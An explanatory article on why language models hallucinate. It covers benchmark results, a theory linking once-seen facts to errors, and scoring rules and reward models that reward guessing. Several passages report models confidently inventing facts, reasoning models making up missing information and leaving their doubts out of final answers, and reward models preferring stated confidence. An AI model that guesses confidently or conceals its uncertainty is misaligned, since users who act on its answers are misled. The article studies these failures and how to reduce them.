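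Models that know very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so it presumably declined nearly all of them. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

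### Equal scores, different behaviour

The net score has a limitation of its own, as two models from the autumn of 2026 show. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 on the original questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 on the same questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A one-point gap on a test of this size could easily be due to chance, so the models are equally good by this measure.

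Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and about 24% wrong. Argon got 50% right and about 8% wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other 42%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 17 more right answers and about 16 more wrong ones, so the two differences roughly cancel when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. About a quarter of its full answers were wrong, compared with about an eighth of Argon's.

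They cancel only because a wrong answer deducts as many points as a right answer adds. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would lead by 67 to 50. With a penalty of two points each, Argon would lead by about 35 to 19. The right penalty depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who can check an answer in a few seconds loses little from a wrong one and may prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it should probably prefer Argon. By the figures in the table, Argon would beat the newer Fable 5.2 only if a wrong answer deducted at least about three times as many points as a right one added.

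Some of the difference may also come from how the models interpret the instructions. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, without saying how confident. A model that interprets this as "more likely than not" will abstain less often than one that interprets it as "nearly certain", even if both are equally good at judging what they know. Distinguishing poor self-knowledge from a low threshold for answering requires more than the net score. The models must also state their confidence, or the same test must be run with several explicit thresholds.

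Artificial Analysis no longer relies on the net score alone. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of its overall index of model ability, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The index weights the two separately but then adds them together, along with scores for coding and science.

### How far models have moved since 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the test's release in November that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* counted four of 40 models above zero. By autumn 2026, the leading models scored in the low forties on the original questions.

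That rise came from both more knowledge and more abstention, and the three largest American developers achieved it in different ways. All the figures in this table are for the original questions, and those for wrong answers are again calculated from the published scores.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% |
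| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 50% | 8% | 15% |

Anthropic's gain came from more correct answers. Fable 5.1 got nearly twice as many questions right as Opus 4.1, and it gave fewer wrong answers only because there were fewer questions left to get wrong. On the questions it didn't get right, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a false answer. OpenAI's newer model got more questions right than its predecessor and was less likely to give a false answer on the rest. Google's gain came from Argon abstaining more often. It got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro but gave only about a fifth as many wrong answers.

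Google's result matters most for honesty, because it shows that a developer can remove most false answers without waiting for a model that knows nearly everything. The drop in right answers also looks modest, at 4 or 5 points compared with earlier Gemini models. Argon may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, a failure that a later section discusses.

In 2025, the models with low hallucination rates were mostly ones that knew less. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' results, at 26%, but got only 16% of the questions right. Models that were better overall weren't consistently better at abstaining. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall index but badly on this test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on it than many stronger ones. Artificial Analysis later recorded a lowest rate of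 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, when the most accurate model, GPT-5.5, got 57% of the questions right. Argon is the first model near the top of the overall index to combine a hallucination rate that low with an accuracy of about 50%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October 2026, which makes these comparisons harder to extend. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, the company dropped questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower on the new set, and the company warns that this reflects the questions and not a decline in the models. But Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46 and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

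One possible explanation is that Argon so rarely answers without good grounds that many of its apparent errors were faults in the old questions. If a reference answer was wrong, a model that gave the correct one lost a point. A few such questions in every hundred would barely change the score of a model with 19 errors, but could account for much of the score of a model with 8. Whatever the cause, one model's rate fell fourfold within a month, which is a reason not to compare figures from version 1 with those from version 1.1.

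The models do not seem to have gained much by memorising published questions. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score between public and private questions was 0.2 points, and the two scores correlated at 0.991.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model should abstain only when it doesn't know that answer. A model should abstain on other questions however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, mixed with answerable ones, and sorts them into six kinds. Of the examples given here, only the one for missing context comes from the paper.

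- **Answer unknown.** Nobody has an agreed answer. Will nuclear war break out in 2050?
- **False premise.** The question assumes something untrue. When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?
- **Stale.** The answer may have changed since the model's training. Who is the prime minister?
- **Subjective.** The answer depends on the person's own views. Is it wrong to eat meat?
- **Missing context.** A necessary fact is absent. How much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram, if the owner doesn't give its weight?
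- **Unclear intent.** The question could mean several things. How far is it to Cambridge?

The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary test problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model might then be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were at the start.

Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They count any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including one that points out a false premise, asks for a missing fact or expresses uncertainty, which is broader than "not attempted" in AA-Omniscience. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so these models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

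Recall among the 20 models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, a much smaller open model, did best on average. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that average recall hardly changed with size, although larger models usually do better on tests of knowledge.

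More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained better on the word problems with missing facts, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training. This may be because they had learned more answers that are now outdated.

### What training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also traced when in training these behaviours arise. They used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, mostly for solving mathematics problems and following checkable instructions.

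The first two stages improved both accuracy and abstention for most kinds of question. The exception was questions with missing context, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that this happened because the example answers included few questions of this kind. The third stage made abstention worse. They suspect that training on problems with clear right answers teaches the model to produce an answer even when a problem has none, an idea discussed in a later section.

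They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from: DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The two models in each pair have the same size and pretraining. Abstention fell by 24% on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning training covered and where accuracy on answerable problems rose. The models often made up the missing fact and then solved the completed problem.

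Longer reasoning didn't correct this. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another. For OpenAI's o1, varying the reasoning effort gave mixed results. Models often expressed doubts in their reasoning, such as noting that something was missing, but left them out of the final answer. In the terms of the survey by Li and colleagues, this looks partly like a failure of self-expression. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision, which also suggests that the models already had some of the ability but weren't using it. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can supply the ability to reason about uncertainty.

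The reliability of the 24% figure depends partly on the grader. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its accuracy must vary with the type of question, and perhaps with the style of the reply, because a grader that mislabelled 12% of all definite answers as abstentions could not have reported almost no abstention on the medical cases. Equally frequent errors in both directions would have made the measured fall smaller than the true one, by pulling high and low scores towards the middle, but uneven errors need not have that effect. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so it doesn't directly check the comparison with reasoning models, which matters most here.

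The comparison also rests on only two pairs of models, all of them open and well behind the current leaders. Evidence from newer systems is mixed. In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' medical test, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as the older GPT-4o, which fits the pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the AA-Omniscience board fit it too, with a hallucination rate of 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high. But Argon has a rate of 4% at its highest reasoning setting, so a model can use a lot of reasoning and still abstain, at least on obscure facts. Argon's score doesn't show whether it would also notice that a word problem lacks a number, because every AA-Omniscience question has an answer.

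### Figures from the laboratories, and answers from day to day

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which outsiders can seldom check. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks one such rate over two days, using archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement.

| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
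| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| When Forlini's article appeared, 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, was also not surprised by late changes, though he wants companies to say what changed. The explanation is plausible, but it gives less reason to trust the original figure. If results really vary by a few points, a reported rate of 4.2% would be hard to distinguish from 2%. Readers would have concluded that Astra hallucinated about a third or about a fifth as often as Sol, depending on which version they saw.

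Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made the more basic complaint that OpenAI's system card, the technical document published with the model, gives hardly any details of the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the change might be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51% that same month, compared with OpenAI's 4%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Artificial Analysis picks difficult questions and divides by the number of replies that were not correct. A test with easier questions, or one that divided by all replies, would give a much lower rate for the same model. But a buyer can't tell from the two figures which of these differences explains the gap.

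Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tests chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent over time, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

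Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to the next.

The report has only 22 questions, all on British affairs, so it can't rank models as AA-Omniscience does. But it covers errors that a test of short facts is bound to miss. For example, if a rule holds in England but not in Scotland, stating it without that limit is only partly right. An honest answer would give the rule and say where it applies, and "I don't know" would be a poor reply.

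Repeating a test daily also shows whether individual answers change. Artificial Analysis runs its questions once because the overall score hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models. But the score can stay steady while individual answers change from run to run, as long as about as many become right as become wrong, and a person who asks a question once gets only one of those answers.

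## Why next-word training produces confident false statements

A model that gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question may have no stored answer. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

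Models copy false statements from their training text, but pretraining would lead to errors even if that text contained none. Kalai and colleagues proved this in their 2026 *Nature* paper, the source of the PGGB example.

A model that produced whole documents at once would face the same difficulty as one that writes one token at a time, because learning to predict each next token amounts to learning how likely whole documents are.

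### Judging answers and producing them

Kalai and colleagues compare producing correct text with a task that is in a sense easier, telling correct text from errors. They start with a set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, where "I don't know" can count as valid. The task, which they call the "is it valid?" problem, is to label examples as valid or as errors. Half the examples come from the training text, which they assume is all valid, and half are errors picked at random.

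Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem, because it gives every text a probability. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of errors. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and an error otherwise. (If a model produced nothing but errors, all equally often, each would have a probability of exactly 1/E.) The researchers prove that

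error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces a text above the threshold and how often such a text occurs in the training distribution.

Suppose someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and ignore "I don't know" as a possible answer for now. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

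The proof looks separately at the two mistakes the classifier can make:

- **It labels an error valid.** Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so this mistake adds that much to the misclassification rate. But the model gives the error a probability above 1/E, so it produces the error more than twice as often as that.
- **It labels a valid text an error.** Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training distribution and therefore 5% of the test. If δ is 0, texts below the threshold also make up 10% of the model's output. Valid texts can account for only a little of that 10%, because there are V of them at most and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors. The error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate, less V/E.

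Adding the two parts gives the bound. V/E is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

### Why prediction training keeps miscalibration small

The bound is weak when δ is large, but pretraining usually keeps δ small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log(probability) over the training texts, so a model lowers it by giving those texts high probabilities.

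Suppose texts above the threshold make up 40% of the training distribution but only 30% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss initially changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't 0, the model can still improve, so training should continue to reduce δ. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, which seems safe for a large network.

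Calibration in this sense concerns how often a model produces a given text, not how much confidence the text expresses. It is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it. The evidence that real pretrained models meet it is indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but this tested choosing among four options rather than writing freely.

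### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by assuming that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. Knowing Einstein's birthday then gives no help with anyone else's. They take N training examples, count the facts that appear exactly once, and divide that count by N to get the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

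error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

In the researchers' example, 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This percentage, called the singleton rate, is the share of all birthday mentions that are the only mention of that person's birthday. If a training set mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10 rather than 2/3.

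The 20% figure also leaves out the smaller terms. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E subtracts about half a percentage point. If the training text has a billion mentions of birthdays, the next term subtracts another half point, which leaves a guaranteed minimum of 19%. With only a million mentions, that term subtracts 12 points and leaves 8%. The true error rate can be higher, since these terms only allow for bad luck in the sample. The researchers describe a calibrated model whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum much above that rate.

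Facts that the model has seen only once don't directly cause errors, but they indicate how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be new, using the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. This works because an observation set aside at random would have been new to the rest exactly when it occurred only once. If a fifth of birthday mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about a fifth of future questions should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

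For those people, the proof treats the correct date as if it were chosen after training. This doesn't affect the result, because the trained model cannot depend on a date that was not in its training data. On average, the classifier is therefore wrong about these people half the time, whatever the model has learned. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so a calibrated model that gives a date for them will almost always be wrong.

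Nearly all capital cities appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. Their main example was trivial reports of who ate what, where and when. They reasoned that if half of such reports appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the reports it wrote.

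A language model's invented facts sound confident because people rarely stop mid-sentence to write that they don't know something, so a model trained to predict their text rarely does so either. It states a date in the same flat wording found in an obituary, even when its probability for that date is 1/365.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the newer theorem already covers text that includes such responses. For each question, a calibrated model declines to answer about as often as responses in the training text do, and that rate need not depend on whether the model has seen the answer. If a tenth of those responses decline, the model will still guess about nine tenths of the time when asked about a person not mentioned in its training text.

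### Models too poor to represent a pattern

Some errors occur because the model fails to capture a learnable pattern. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

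Letter counting is a more recent case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. A model receives this word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly found one D.

Invented references probably belong here too. They were among the most notorious early hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala cite lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases. The theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't explain them well, because a published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's website, a publication index and other articles' reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala concluded that inventing references isn't statistically inevitable, and suggested limited capacity as one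 possible cause. The *Nature* paper likewise suggests that the model may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This reasoning is by elimination and relies on how publishing works, not on a count of references in real training text.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a more exact account of how limited capacity could have this effect. They assume the model has seen every fact but can store only a limited amount of information about each. It has to score claims by how likely they are to be true, and false claims vastly outnumber true ones. Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training loss, the best strategy is to score all the facts highly, give most false claims zero, and give the remaining false claims the same high score as the facts. This strategy does better than forgetting some facts or being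 slightly unsure of everything.

Their formula shows that avoiding this takes a lot of storage. A memory that accepts every fact, and wrongly accepts a share ε of false claims, needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is about 10 bits to limit errors to one false claim in a thousand, and about 20 for one in a million. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so even at one in a thousand, about 30% of people would still have at least one that the model scores as highly as a true one. Guo and Li observed the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on book numbers (ISBNs).

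If this account is right, more training text alone won't stop models from inventing references, but letting them look references up should help, because the facts no longer have to fit in the model's memory. The account applies to facts the model could not store precisely enough. A later section discusses wrong answers about facts a model has demonstrably stored.

### How well the theory fits experiments

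Several of the theory's simplifications make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real training text contains falsehoods, people ask questions unlike those in the training text, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to raise the error rate. But the theory also assumes that answers are random, which makes the task harder. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned such habits would make fewer errors. For partly predictable facts, the minimum error rate may therefore be below the singleton rate.

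Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between once-seen facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and trained them on 10,000 records listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, because its lower bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of once-seen facts, and miscalibration rose too.

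They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. In one experiment, they worsened calibration on purpose by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

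This supports the theory's claim that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, but it is weak evidence that repetition is a remedy. Late repetition made hallucination worse in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Early repetition reduced it in those models, but only by 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns measured the hallucination rate in text the models wrote freely, and they warn that a model may just mention the repeated facts more often, which would lower the rate even if the model had not learned when to stay silent. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on their theory.

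In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) question the 2023 theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, since some untested scientific ideas are much more plausible than others. Under that assumption, a model can almost never say anything both new and correct, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If the ideas a model proposes instead have an even chance of being true, it should make about one discovery for every false one.

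To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted how many proposals matched results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once consistently made more correct discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. Removing rare facts from the training text might therefore reduce hallucination but also lead to fewer useful new ideas, at least in fields where the unknown facts follow some pattern.

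### Whether false statements are unavoidable

The theorems apply only to models with a small δ. A model that replies "I don't know" about every person whose birthday it has never seen makes no errors about these people. But its δ on those questions is 1, because its training text always gives a date, and this brings the bound down to zero or below. Pretraining would push the model away from this behaviour, but post-training need not, because it can reward something other than prediction.

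Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that uses a database and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They separately attribute chatbots' continued guessing after post-training to how developers score them, which the next section covers.

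Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. A model that confidently gave 7 March as the birthday of everyone it didn't know would be badly miscalibrated and nearly always wrong. More generally, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the main assumptions of the 2023 theorem, a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. Hallucination depends on whether the model makes new claims about arbitrary facts, which a model that abstains doesn't do.

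*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) makes the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate. Its argument uses diagonalisation. The simplest version lists all the models in some class, pairs each with a different question, and defines the correct answer to each question as anything other than the paired model's reply. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and an extension of the argument shows that each gets infinitely many wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to conclude that neither size nor training can eliminate hallucination.

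The proof is mathematically sound, but it shows less than the word "inevitable" suggests. It defines the "correct" answers solely to contradict the models, so it gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or references in particular. It also counts any reply other than the correct one as a hallucination, even "I don't know", so the database program counts as hallucinating although it never states anything false.

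A model that gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions may still make errors only rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that the errors can be made very rare. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and a model could fail on all of them without any user noticing. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for an algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. In some cases, the algorithm can never stop making errors entirely, but it can make them an ever smaller share of its output. In others, it cannot succeed no matter how high an error rate is allowed.

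The practical obstacle to abstaining is that the model also withholds right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones sharply enough. The loss seems to have been much smaller for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which lost few right answers compared with Gemini 3 Pro. However, Argon may also know more than the older model, which would hide some of the loss.

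## How scoring and later training reward guessing

Most tests give no credit for withholding an answer, so a model that withholds doubtful answers loses points on those it would have gotten right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why chatbots keep guessing after post-training. Developers already have methods that reduce hallucination, but they choose between models and methods largely by test scores, and a method that makes a model say "I don't know" more often usually lowers its score.

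### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, where q is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one of the plausible answers must have some chance of being right.

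If a wrong answer deducts L points, the expected score for answering becomes

q − (1 − q) × L

which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). The last column of the table applies this to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
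| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Abstaining scores 0 under every rule, so the model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the last two. A test can create the same incentives by giving credit for abstention. If "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, a right answer one point and a wrong answer nothing, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

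Two small OpenAI models show how much the rule matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although nearly four fifths of the answers it gave were wrong. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. OpenAI's own figures, which Kalai and colleagues quoted when they announced the first version of their paper in 2025, show the same pattern, with error rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for the other model.

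The researchers then told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so its score had been lower only because it abstained. It also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it added were right, compared with 43% of the original ones.

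### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known mid-2025 leaderboards to find out how common accuracy-only scoring is. The tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice science and general knowledge), a set of hard competition mathematics problems, SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. On SWE-bench, for example, the response "I can't find the bug" scores the same as a broken repair.

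The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But the grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero, but its answers would still mislead anyone who ignored the confidence figures.

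The survey is stronger evidence that most tests reward guessing than that tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assert that developers optimise for these scores, but they don't measure how strongly the scores affect what developers release. The pressure to score well can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini and Google released Gemini 4 Argon even though each got fewer factual questions right than an earlier model from the same company. Some scoreboards, such as Artificial Analysis' index, now also take hallucination into account.

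### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests so that each question states how the test scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. Older tests with penalties usually applied them only at the scoring stage, so a model could not adjust its caution to match them. The paper's authors doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much, because accuracy tests would still outnumber them.

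The researchers tested this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The researchers applied this check to four leading models of early 2026, using all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

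| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score with L = 0 stated | Score with L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question didn't state a rule, the check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question did state the rule, the check improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9.

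When L = 0, a model should never abstain, so the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains in the L = 0 column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they do not measure abstention.

If the researchers had deducted a point for each wrong answer without telling the models, the check would still have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Telling the models about the penalty also helps, because they adapt to it. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the check. Conversely, when told to guess, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% right instead of 37%, so it could have correctly answered some of the questions it had earlier declined.

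The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The test can detect this form of overconfidence without requiring the models to state a confidence figure.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are closer to real use in one respect, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about the load limit of a lift needs a more cautious answer than someone who asks what an acronym stands for. A model that responds correctly to a stated penalty may still misjudge how cautious to be when none is stated. The three-way scoring also has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1853", which can be more useful than either an unqualified answer or a refusal.

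### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Test scores affect a model only through its developers' decisions, but the rewards used in post-training change the model directly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When developers want the scores to reflect human preferences, they usually train a separate reward model on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred.

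*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence regardless of quality. The researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even for rejected responses. When the preferred response had the low number and the rejected one had the high number, the reward models scored the rejected response higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

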